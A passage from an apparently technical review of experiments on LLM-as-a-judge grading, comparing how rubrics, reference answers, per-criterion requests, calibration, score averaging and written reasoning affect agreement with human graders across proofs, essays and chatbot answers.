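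Much of o3's improvement came from grading less leniently. With neither document it gave 0.92 points too many on average, and with both it gave almost exactly the right total. Its ranking of proofs for the same problem improved less, with Kendall's tau rising from 0.435 to 0.502. DeepSeek-R1 improved in both its scoring and its ranking. Its tau rose from 0.102 with neither document, which is close to a random order, to 0.450 with the marking scheme.

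The extra points went mainly to bad proofs. On proofs the experts scored from 0 to 2, o3 without either document gave 1.7 points too many on average. On proofs they scored from 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points less than it did with both documents. Ma and colleagues conclude that a grader without this context has trouble judging how much progress a proof has made. Some nearly worthless proofs would therefore get middling grades, making them harder for a person checking the grades to spot.

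The experts had graded with the same marking scheme that the model received, so the model had the text behind the human scores. When Ma and colleagues substituted a different scheme for the same problem, o3's accuracy fell, even though the experts had treated the original as a guide rather than a strict checklist. Part of the measured benefit therefore comes from the model sharing a standard with these graders. A rubric that a teacher writes after the human grading is finished should give a smaller gain.

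In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder material. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors meant to lose specific points under the marking scheme. This produced 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs with human grades. Agreement between the two human annotators was 0.76, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. Fourteen model configurations graded the proofs with both the marking scheme and the reference solution, and then with neither.

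When each model took a majority vote over 16 attempts, the two documents raised kappa by 0.06 on average. Every model scored below 0.70 with them and at or below 0.53 without them. The effect varied widely around the average, as these single-attempt results show.

| Grading model | Weighted kappa with both | Weighted kappa with neither |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.631 | 0.396 |
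| GPT-5 | 0.557 | 0.435 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.421 | 0.455 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.287 | 0.448 |

Ten configurations agreed better with the human grades when they had the documents, and four agreed worse. Ospanov and colleagues examined some of the smaller models, which often could not follow the reference solution and made up content instead. With 48 proofs from only six problems, a small difference such as GPT-5-mini's could be due to chance. Qwen3.5-27B's drop of 0.161 is less likely to be, since its kappa usually varied by only a few hundredths between attempts.

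The documents also had the opposite effect on leniency from the one Ma and colleagues saw. With both documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more than a point too many on average, and with neither it gave about half a point too few. This may be because each proof was an altered copy of a correct solution, so a model that compared it with the reference would have found much matching text and might have overlooked the damaged step. Students' proofs seldom resemble the official solution so closely. The researchers always removed both documents together, so the experiment cannot show which one caused the problem.

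A third study found that a rubric gave almost no benefit on pass-or-fail verdicts. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-30B judged 204 proofs that humans had labelled correct or incorrect. Of the proofs it passed, only 23% were correct without a rubric and 24% with one. Both times the model passed virtually every correct proof but also too many incorrect ones, and the rubric did not make it stricter. A more demanding prompt with no rubric raised the share of passed proofs that were correct to 58%.

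The same addition worked very well on problems with a whole number as the answer. In the experiment by Mahdavi and colleagues, the rubric raised the share of passed solutions that had the right answer from 60% to 92%. Half of all the solutions were right, so passing everything would have given 50%. A grader that knows the right number can compare it with the solution's answer, but a correct proof is less useful for finding a gap in another proof, especially one that takes a different route.

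### Essays, summaries and stories

For general qualities of writing, detailed rubrics have made less difference. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) tested models on eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria, without giving them reference answers. With the simplest prompt, the models gave a quality score from 1 to 5. The next prompt also named a criterion, such as "logicality", without defining it. The most detailed prompt defined the criterion and described each score.

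Murugadoss and colleagues report that more detailed rubrics raised correlation with human ratings by at most 4% overall. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was 0.414 with the simplest prompt, 0.468 when the prompt named the quality being graded, and 0.469 with the full rubric. Defining the quality added almost nothing, presumably because the model already understood the word much as the human raters did. The full rubric helped the small Llama 3 8B more, raising its correlation from 0.294 to 0.352, but Phi-3's fell from 0.367 to 0.334.

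The averages conceal the cases where a rubric is useful. The correlations below are averages over the grading models.

| Material | Simple prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| Conversations (Topical Chat) | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Roscoe) | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
| Creative stories (TheNextChapter) | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |

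Summaries and conversations are graded on familiar criteria such as fluency and coherence. The story dataset uses less common ones, including how closely a story relates to its prompt. On that dataset, the correlation was 0.147 higher with the full rubric than with the simple prompt. This is consistent with the idea that a rubric helps by supplying a standard the model would not otherwise have applied.

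Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text, sometimes matched human fluency ratings better than scores from any prompt. The researchers calculated it without asking the models for a grade. It correlated with human fluency ratings at 0.430, against 0.312 for scores given with the full rubric.

A rubric could not make up for a grader's inability to do the task. GPT-4 Turbo's scores for logical correctness had a correlation of 0.68 with human scores, while Llama 3 70B's had a correlation of 0.34. All the models except GPT-4 gave mostly high scores, even to wrong answers. Every model in this experiment is now several generations old, so the individual figures are weak evidence about current graders.

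Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, tested how detailed a rubric a model needs to grade essays. Four small or mid-sized models graded 12,100 English essays by non-native speakers. The models used the test's original 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary of it, or only an instruction to rate the essay from 0 to 5. Yoshida measured how well the models' scores agreed with expert ratings of low, medium or high.

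Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B all did significantly better with a rubric than without one. The difference between the full rubric and the summary was less than 0.01 in weighted kappa for Claude and Llama, and was not significant for GPT-4o-mini. With so many essays, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. With either version, agreement was around 0.6, well below the 0.8 to 0.9 that Yoshida gives as typical between experts.

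Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed less with the experts as the rubric grew longer, because it gave higher scores. The scale conversion may have exaggerated the drop in agreement. Yoshida counted any model score above 3 as high, exactly 3 as medium and anything below 3 as low. If a model raises many essays from 3 to 4, they move from medium to high even if the model still ranks them sensibly.

### Why the results differ

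A rubric can improve agreement only by adding information the grading model lacks. In the essay and summary experiments, naming the quality or describing it briefly was nearly enough, since most graders share a rough idea of fluent writing. But general knowledge of writing does not show that an examiner gives two points for one step of a proof and one point for another.

The rest of the prompt can also make a rubric redundant. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares how people and models reason about detective cases, tested adding a model-written rubric or leaving out the solution to the case. The grading prompt already contained other guidance. In every version, GPT-4.1 gave exactly the same grade as a human on 85% to 87% of questions. Two humans gave the same grade on 89%, so there was little room for improvement.

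This also explains why Lin disagrees with Ma and colleagues about whether the rubric or the reference answer matters more. Many of Lin's questions had a definite official answer that covered most of what the score levels described. In Ma and colleagues' data, the marking scheme was derived from the reference solution. One scheme gives two points for a particular counting argument and two more for the conclusion drawn from it, so it contains the main steps of the solution as well as their point values. The solution alone doesn't show how many points an incomplete proof should get, and the experts had the scheme when they scored the proofs. Lin's experiment had no human scores, so it could not measure whether a model matched human decisions about partial credit.

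How useful a rubric appears also depends on the statistic reported. Yamauchi and colleagues and Murugadoss and colleagues reported correlations, which would show no benefit from a rubric that corrected a consistent leniency. When o3 graded proofs with both documents instead of neither, its average error fell by 43%, but its rank correlation rose by only 0.067. Reporting only the rank correlation would have made the documents look much less useful than they were to someone who needs the right mark.

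Finally, a capable model can supply some of what the prompt leaves out. It can solve a mathematics problem and compare the student's answer with its own, which is probably why grading of the mathematics question in Lin's experiment held up without the official answer. The newest models are much better at Olympiad mathematics than those that Ospanov and colleagues tested, so their grading may suffer less without a reference solution. They still could not work out how many points an examiner has decided to give for an unfinished proof.

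## Experiments that change how the rubric is written and applied

These experiments tested adding graded examples to the rubric, asking the model about each criterion in a separate request, combining the criterion scores with a formula, and having a model improve the rubric's wording. The results conflict most over splitting a rubric into its criteria, which brought scores closer to human scores in some experiments and further from them in others.

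### Adding examples and context

Huynh and colleagues tested several of these choices on the same set of student essays and chatbot answers. The essays came from three assignments, one that asked for an opinion and two that asked about a text the students had read. Human graders had scored the essays overall and on separate criteria, five for the opinion essays and four for each of the other assignments. The chatbot answers responded to 50 instructions, and three experts had rated them overall and on yes-or-no questions about each requirement. Only the rubrics for the grading models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, changed, while the people always used the original rubrics.

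In the basic version, the model graded one criterion per request and saw no examples. The edited version added three graded essays (strong, average and weak) and some of the human graders' instructions, such as the rule that an unfinished essay earns credit for what the student completed. With these additions, Kendall's tau for GPT-4o rose significantly on all 13 criteria, by 0.05 on average. For Llama, it rose significantly on two criteria and fell significantly on three.

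All three falls were on the opinion essays, where GPT-4o improved most. Llama was well ahead on these essays before the additions. For word choice, its tau was 0.547 and GPT-4o's was 0.452, which rose to 0.554 with the additions. The other four criteria followed a similar pattern, so the additions brought GPT-4o roughly to Llama's starting level. They may have supplied something that only GPT-4o lacked, much as a whole rubric helps only a model that would otherwise apply a different standard. The experiment added the examples and the extra instructions together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

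Using more examples did not always help. The prompts that asked for one overall score originally contained 10 to 18 graded essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's tau on the opinion essays from 0.437 to 0.387, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on one of the reading assignments. Unlike the examples for that reading assignment, the opinion examples explained why each essay received its score, so Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations may help more than the scores.

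Examples also have to match the task. For the chatbot answers, the three examples showed how to answer yes-or-no questions about other instructions, and adding them made no significant difference to either model.

### One request or one per criterion

Huynh and colleagues also compared using a separate request for each criterion with using a single request that listed them all. Separate requests gave Llama a significantly higher tau on 11 of the 13 essay criteria and a significantly lower one on none. They gave GPT-4o a significantly higher tau on six criteria and a significantly lower one on four.

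On the chatbot answers, putting all the yes-or-no questions in one request lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.464 to 0.167 and Llama's from 0.445 to 0.166, because both models answered "yes" far too often. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which an early judgment influences later ones. As further evidence of an order effect, they note that agreement on the reading assignments was lowest for the third of four criteria in a batch. But that criterion, language, also had low agreement when the model graded it alone, so it may be harder to grade.

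Newer models can have the same problem with long material. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human-labelled cases in which a model has to decide whether a text meets one criterion. The texts include research reports of about 7,100 tokens and logs of AI agents writing software, which average 49,400 tokens. Six models judged a fifth of the cases, first with one criterion per request and then with several.

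On the research reports, grading several criteria in one request changed accuracy only slightly, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. On the coding logs, every model was less accurate once a request contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten percentage points. The evidence for one criterion may be scattered across many steps of a log, and a batch requires the model to find the evidence for several criteria at once.

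Separate requests use more tokens, since each one includes the whole text again. In a test by Hong and colleagues, grading an essay trait by trait used 5,774 tokens on average, compared with 1,421 for one overall score.

Peng and colleagues also changed how strictly the prompt told models to judge. Telling models to require that each criterion be explicitly and completely met raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on the coding logs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. When they read the strongest models' mistakes, they found that the models commonly either accepted partial evidence as enough or added a requirement that the criterion did not contain. A stricter prompt would reduce the first kind of mistake but could increase the second, so an instruction that makes one model more accurate can make another less accurate.

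### Turning criterion scores into a grade

After a model scores each criterion, the scores must be combined into a grade. Huynh and colleagues used two rules for this. When comparing essays, they ranked one above another only if it scored higher on at least one criterion and lower on none, a rule Pan and colleagues also used. For chatbot answers, the grade was the share of questions that the model answered "yes".

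The table compares these combined results with a single overall score from the same model. Each figure is the tau between the model's results and people's overall ratings. All prompts included three graded examples.

| Material | GPT-4o, overall score | GPT-4o, criteria combined | Llama, overall score | Llama, criteria combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion essays | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.571 | 0.470 |
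| Reading assignment, general rubric | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.707 |
| Reading assignment, specific rubric | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.585 | 0.459 | 0.578 | 0.424 |

On essays, the two methods came out about even, except for Llama on the opinion essays. On chatbot answers, combining the criteria was much worse for both models. Counting the "yes" answers gives every question the same weight, so a formatting detail matters as much as the main request, and the experts presumably didn't weigh them equally in their overall ratings. The essay comparison is imperfect for a different reason, which is that the separate criteria came from another project and don't quite match the overall rubric. For example, they include spelling and grammar, which graders of the opinion essays were told to ignore in the overall score.

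The criterion scores also contained less separate information than they appear to. GPT-4o's ranking of the essays by criteria closely matched its overall ranking, with a tau of 0.84 to 0.88 when its prompts included the additions. For people, tau was 0.59 to 0.68, although the gap is partly because different people gave the two sets of scores. If a model's criterion scores mostly repeat its general impression, five such scores provide less evidence about an essay than five independent checks would.

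### RAND's comparison of five methods

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) compared five ways of grading on four sets of expert-graded material. The simplest was a single prompt containing the task, the answer and the complete scoring scale. Two methods split the rubric into parts. For essays and for chatbot replies to harmful requests, a model broke the rubric into a tree of weighted criteria, and software fitted the weights to practice answers that models had written and scored and an expert had looked over. For biology answers and for logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, the grading model checked each required element in a separate request, and software added up the results. In the fourth method, a model rewrote the rubric, and in the fifth, a program called DSPy tuned the prompt.

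These are the average errors for GPT-4.1, as a share of the scoring scale.

| Method | Essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric prompt | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rubric split into criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Prompt tuned by software | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

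Dev and colleagues tested five models, and splitting the rubric gave a larger error than using a single prompt in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and material. Splitting reduced the error only for the three smaller models on the biology answers, some of which had to contain more than 20 elements. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, but the other two improvements were small enough to be due to chance.

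Splitting the rubric into sub-criteria hurt grading most on replies to harmful requests. The expert score was the number of people, out of three, who judged that the chatbot had done what the request asked. A reply that refuses politely and then gives some background might meet several of the nine sub-criteria and get a middling total, even though all three people would say it refused. This explanation is a guess, but it fits a task that depends on one decision, whether the chatbot complied.

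Dev and colleagues also report that the single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker grading models that received the same rubric. The weaker model was Prometheus 1, an older open model trained for grading, on replies to harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA-ordering logs. The reduction therefore measures the advantage of a better model. All five methods used a rubric, so the experiment can't show how much the rubric contributed.

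A small pilot study compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts who used the same rubric. On essays, GPT-4.1's error was three points lower than that of three administrative assistants, a significant difference. On biology answers, its error was 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants, which was not significant. A person with no training in the subject may therefore be a poor choice for checking the model's grades.

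### Having a model rewrite the rubric

In RAND's comparison, a model rewrote the rubrics into longer ones, with instructions to add a role for the grader, a step-by-step decision procedure and examples of difficult cases. The new rubrics made little difference for most models on essays. On replies to harmful requests, they raised every model's error to at least 0.436, whereas Prometheus 1 had an error of 0.346 with the original rubric. Four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437, which suggests that the new rubric pushed them towards the same wrong scores. A few human-graded examples would have exposed the problem before anyone used the rubric.

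A more cautious approach is to rewrite only the parts of a rubric that models interpret differently. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with five grading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models first judged a sample of texts against each clause of the rubric. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses that had caused the most disagreement, after seeing the texts the models had disagreed on and the reasons they gave. Where possible, it also attached examples that all five models had passed or all five had failed. Human scores were used only to test the result.

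Any edit that adds examples might make models agree more, so Han and Kim tested whether choosing the disputed clauses made a difference. As a control, they had the same model rewrite an equal number of random clauses from the rest of the rubric. The table shows the results for news summaries from SummEval. Agreement among the models is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with experts by the tau between the models' average score and the experts' average.

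| Rubric | Agreement among models | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Original, presented as a list of clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Random other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| Whole rubric rewritten once | 0.570 | 0.501 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the models by 0.069, while rewriting random clauses had almost no effect. Disagreement had therefore identified wording that the models interpreted differently. But agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021), which is consistent with a small gain, a small loss or no change. Han and Kim point out that disagreement reveals which clauses are ambiguous, but not which meaning the human graders had in mind. The rewriting model can therefore lead all the grading models to the same wrong reading.

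The random edits gave slightly higher agreement with people than the targeted ones on all three datasets. The difference was 0.022 on SummEval, where the interval only just included zero, and smaller on the other two. This is weak evidence that the targeted edits did harm, but it does not support improving a rubric by aiming for agreement among models. Anyone who looks for wrong grades where models disagree would also have fewer disagreements to investigate after the rewriting, with no sign that fewer grades were wrong.

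The other two datasets showed no clear effect. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations judged by physicians, the procedure rewrote only five of 34 criteria, which applied to 15% of the graded items. None of the five had suitable examples to attach. Agreement with the physicians fell by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for their nine planned comparisons. On ratings of conversations from Topical Chat, agreement among the models rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 that Han and Kim had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting. That dataset was small, and the models already agreed fairly well on it.

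One HealthBench criterion shows how wording can cause a wrong grade even when the model's explanation is correct. The criterion passes a reply only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply consisting of questions failed the criterion, but then marked it as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Stating what the reply should do, instead of what it should avoid, would make this mistake less likely.

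When a model rewrites a rubric, human scores can help it choose between interpretations. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, started with texts that people had scored without recording their reasons. A reasoning model graded each text several times, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that ended in the human score. Another model then summarized this reasoning as step-by-step instructions and used typical remarks from it to write fuller score descriptions. For example, the original rubric described a story rated 2 for complexity as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The new rubric added that the story's elements were underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected.

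The new guidelines significantly improved models' agreement with people and with one another. A model can reach the right score through different reasoning from the person's, since even a random guess on a five-point scale is right a fifth of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the reconstructed reasons as a practical substitute for the person's own. Unlike Han and Kim's procedure, theirs used information about the human standard, which is probably why it also improved agreement with people.

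### Extracting components and quoting evidence

Some methods split the work of grading but still let a model choose the final score. *AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, used two requests for each answer. In one example, students had to say which plastic stretched most and how to improve the experiment. The rubric gave three points for a valid conclusion and two improvements. The first request produced a record of whether the conclusion was valid and which improvements the student suggested. The second request gave the model this record, the rubric and the original answer, and the model assigned the score. The researchers designed the record's format by hand for each rubric.

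The experiment covered three models and four sets of student work. The two-step method produced a higher quadratic weighted kappa than asking for a score directly in nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. On long essays, kappa rose from 0.428 to 0.575 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.251 to 0.344 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's share of exactly matching scores fell from 28.0% to 26.9%, so its kappa rose because its errors were smaller.

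The three losses were on simpler short-answer tasks. Llama 3.1 70B's kappa fell from 0.533 to 0.504 on science answers and from 0.704 to 0.660 on biology answers, where the rubric only required the grader to count correct elements. Wang and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the first step can outweigh its benefit when the task is already easy. They found that 86% of the biology counts exactly matched human annotations, so about one in seven was wrong going into the second step.

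AutoSCORE did much worse when Hong and colleagues ran it on other material. Its kappa was lower than that of direct scoring in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Two of those results may be faulty, because the same figure, 0.0419, appears for both a small and a large Llama model. Even without them, the original paper's gains did not carry over reliably to new rubrics and datasets.

Hong and colleagues' system, Rulers, has three stages. First, a model turns the rubric into a checklist that stays fixed for every answer. Second, the grading model marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and supports its judgments with exact quotations. Software checks that each quotation appears in the cited sentence, but it cannot tell whether the quotation justifies the mark. Third, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-graded answers converts the results to the human scale.

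The table gives the weighted kappa for GPT-4o-mini. For the second column, Hong and colleagues applied the same kind of calibration to scores from a single direct prompt.

| Material | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | Rulers | Rulers without quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 | 0.683 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.374 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 | 0.509 |
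| Text written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 | 0.561 |

Rulers had the highest agreement each time, but calibration alone accounted for between a third and just over half of the improvement. On summaries, the remaining advantage was within the margin of error, and with 100 human-graded answers instead of 200, the calibrated direct score did better than Rulers.

The comparison also favours Rulers because its calibration uses more information. Calibrating a direct score can only adjust one number, for example to correct a grader that is too strict. Rulers calibrates with a separate score for each trait, so it can also learn how much weight the human graders gave to organization or evidence. The versions of Rulers with a stage removed kept this calibration too, so the results don't show how well the checklist and quotations would work for someone with no human-graded answers.

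Removing the quotations lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.05 across all four datasets, but each drop was about as large as its statistical uncertainty or smaller. Quoting evidence may therefore improve scores a little, apart from any help it gives a person who checks them. It suits criteria such as spelling, where a mistake is easy to quote, better than criteria such as tone, which no single sentence demonstrates. When Rulers cannot find direct evidence, it lowers its confidence or requests human review.

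### Why the results on splitting conflict

The methods differ most clearly in how they reach the final score. In the experiments by Huynh and colleagues and by Dev and colleagues, a formula combined the separate judgments. In AutoSCORE, the model could look at the original answer again and correct a bad record before choosing a score. AutoSCORE and Huynh and colleagues' experiment used the same set of opinion essays. On those essays, splitting the grading barely helped GPT-4o when a formula set the final score, but clearly helped when the model chose it. The two experiments used different statistics and prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

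Rulers uses a formula fitted to human grades, whereas Dev and colleagues fitted their weights to answers that models had written and scored. An expert corrected any scores that looked wrong, but real graded answers would probably still have been a better guide to how the experts weighed the criteria. The wrong weights can make the total less accurate even if every separate judgment is right.

AutoSCORE compared a two-step method, in which the model wrote notes about the answer before scoring it, with a baseline in which the model scored the answer in one step. Some of the gain might have come from writing anything relevant before scoring. Testing this would require a baseline in which the model writes free-form notes of similar length before scoring.

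Separate requests helped in RuVerBench and hurt in RAND's result for long logs, but the two studies asked different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Peng and colleagues needed a verdict on every criterion and compared ways of getting it. Dev and colleagues needed one total from 0 to 6 and found that asking for it directly worked better than adding up separate verdicts. The RuVerBench result is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to know which requirements an answer missed, and the RAND result to someone who wants only an overall grade.

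The choice of statistic could also contribute. A model that is slightly too strict on every item gives totals that are much too low. This raises the average error, which RAND used, but doesn't necessarily lower tau, which Huynh and colleagues used.

Weaker models seem to gain more from handling one criterion at a time, as Llama did on essays and the smaller models did on RAND's biology answers. But AutoSCORE helped GPT-4o on science and biology answers and hurt the larger Llama model, so model strength is not the only factor. Most of these comparisons used models without hidden reasoning. A model with hidden reasoning can go through the criteria one by one before giving a single score, so splitting the rubric may now make less difference on short answers. The newer models in RuVerBench still lost accuracy when they had to check several criteria against a long log.

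## Experiments that ask the grading model to reason before scoring

The advice to let a grading model reason covers four different practices. For the ice question, they would look like this.

| Practice | What the model does | Can the reasons affect the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Free explanation first | Writes whatever seems relevant about the student's answer, then "2 out of 6" | Yes |
| Explanation afterwards | Writes "2 out of 6", then defends it | No, though the request to explain can |
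| Prescribed steps | Follows steps in the prompt, such as quoting what the student wrote about density and comparing it with the reference answer, then scores | Yes |
| Trained reasoning | Works through the answer at length, often out of sight, because its developer trained it to | Yes |

In several experiments, the model that supposedly does not reason still writes a sentence or two before its verdict, so these experiments compare long reasoning with short reasoning rather than with no reasoning.

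### Before or after the score

In 2023, Chiang and Lee directly tested the order of reasoning and scoring. ChatGPT rated news summaries and conversational replies on four qualities each, and the researchers averaged 20 ratings per text. The table shows the correlation with human ratings, averaged over all eight qualities.

| What ChatGPT had to write | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Only a number | 0.39 |
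| A rating in any form | 0.49 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.52 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.56 |

Explaining afterwards accounts for 0.12 of the total gain of 0.17, even though the explanations came too late to affect the rating. Analysing first did better than explaining afterwards on seven of the eight qualities, but Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better. Their rank correlations don't show which order is better either. For the conversations, the two orders have the same Kendall's tau to three decimals on all four qualities, which looks like a copying error.

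That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete. More recent experiments tend to ask for the reasons before the score every time, so they can show whether reasons help but not whether the order matters.

Bavaresco and colleagues made the broadest comparison of grading with and without written reasoning. Their standard prompt told 11 models to answer with one of the permitted labels and not to explain. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead did not systematically improve agreement with people across the 20 datasets, though this overall result could hide gains on a few of them. Many of the datasets involve judgments close to impressions, such as whether a sentence is acceptable English or a reply is engaging, so there may be little to work out.

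### How to calculate a mean score

Written reasoning may also discard useful information, as Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one. At the point in the reply where the score belongs, software can therefore read off the probability of each score. The usual practice is to keep only the most probable score, called the mode. The alternative is to multiply each score by its probability and add up the results:

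mean score = Σ k × P(k)

Suppose a grader reads two answers, and only the scores 3, 4 and 5 have any noticeable probability.

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, scored at once | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.30 |
| Answer B, scored at once | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.80 |
| Answer A, after reasoning | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 4 | 4.01 |
| Answer B, after reasoning | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 4 | 3.99 |

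The modal scores are tied. A's mean score is half a point higher when the grader scores immediately, but only 0.02 points higher when it writes out its reasoning first.

The probabilities concentrate on one score because the model has already written one explanation. Before it writes anything, many explanations of its score for answer A are possible. Perhaps 40% of them praise the answer and end in a 5, 50% call it solid and end in a 4, and 10% focus on a flaw and end in a 3. If the model gives a score at once, its probabilities roughly reflect all of these. Once it has written that the answer is solid, a 5 would be inconsistent with that text, so nearly all the probability moves to 4. The 97% then measures how well a 4 fits that explanation, and no longer reflects the chance, almost as high, that the model would have written a different explanation ending in a 5.

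One way to recover the spread is to have the model write several explanations and average the scores. Yamauchi and colleagues did this with five, but each extra explanation adds to the cost.

### What the lost spread costs

Wang and colleagues measured the effect with four models that scored chatbot answers from 1 to 9. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the score probabilities averaged 0.82 points without written reasoning and 0.31 points with it. They then checked how often the better of two answers got the higher score, counting a tie as half right. These are the percentages on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a labelled winner.

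| Grading model | Mode, reasons first | Mode, score only | Mean, reasons first | Mean, score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Leaving out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points with the mode and 6.5 points with the mean. Across all tests, the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases. When models scored answers and the researchers took the mean, leaving out the reasoning gave better results in 30 of 40 cases.

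Much of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from breaking ties. Without written reasons, the two answers had the same modal score in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's. In those pairs, comparing the means still identified the better answer about 70% of the time.

Reasoning lowered accuracy by a large amount only for the small models. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by at most about a point on RewardBench and was slightly higher with reasoning on MT-Bench. But the small models needed reasoning when they had to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Without it, Prometheus 2's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a model, so reasoning helps a weak model more than the loss of spread hurts it.

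These tests measure whether a grader ranks two answers correctly, so small differences in the mean score matter a great deal. They matter less to a teacher who reports whole marks. A wide spread of scores could also warn someone that a particular grade is doubtful, but reasoning before scoring removes most of that warning.

Training can help a model use reasoning and mean scores together. Ordinary training treats a score as another word, so if the right score is 1, it penalizes a guess of 5 no more than a guess of 2. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) instead penalized the squared distance between the model's mean score and the right one. They trained Mistral 7B in several ways and averaged the correlation between its scores and the reference scores across four test sets.

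| Training | Score only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the score the model prints | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| On the mean score | 0.623 | 0.650 |

Reasons raised the correlation in both rows, but using the mean raised it more. The 0.650 correlation also depended on training the model with its own explanations. With GPT-4's explanations, the correlation was 0.556, lower than when training on the mean with no reasons. GPT-4 had supplied the scores in the training data, so the model was partly learning to grade like GPT-4 rather than like a person.

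### Prescribed steps

A model asked to reason freely decides for itself what to examine. A prompt can instead set out the steps, such as finding the main claim of a proof, checking it and only then awarding points. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, a paper at ICLR 2026, compares the two approaches on human-graded competition mathematics. Free reasoning often made the grading less consistent and had no significant effect on performance. Structured reasoning made up for this and often brought scores closer to human grades than scoring without any reasoning did. The benefit was clearest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

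The most dependable method was a single prompt that told the model to compare the student's solution with a reference answer. It was among the top three methods for all five grading models and the best for three of them. Procedures that used several requests, such as a debate, did worse. Comparing with a reference is itself a prescribed step, but the grader must be able to follow the reference. Some of the smaller models that Ospanov and colleagues tested often could not.

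*Mixture of Graders* extends the comparison to 13 strategies and includes 1,000 solutions to 500 problems. Comparing with a reference was still the best strategy on average, but another strategy did best on 76% of problems. That percentage is weak evidence that the right steps vary by problem, because if 13 equally good strategies differed only by luck, any one of them would miss first place on 92% of problems. Stronger evidence is that a small program, which chose a strategy after seeing only the problem and its reference answer, reduced the mean squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy.

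Evaluation steps add little when they only restate the task. Chiang and Lee tested G-Eval's self-written steps separately, with ChatGPT printing only a number. On summaries, the steps raised the correlation with human ratings for coherence from 0.344 to 0.450 but lowered it for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319. On conversations, the steps barely changed the correlation for three qualities and lowered it for the fourth. Chiang and Lee note that the steps often just paraphrased the criteria already in the prompt.

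### When long reasoning pays

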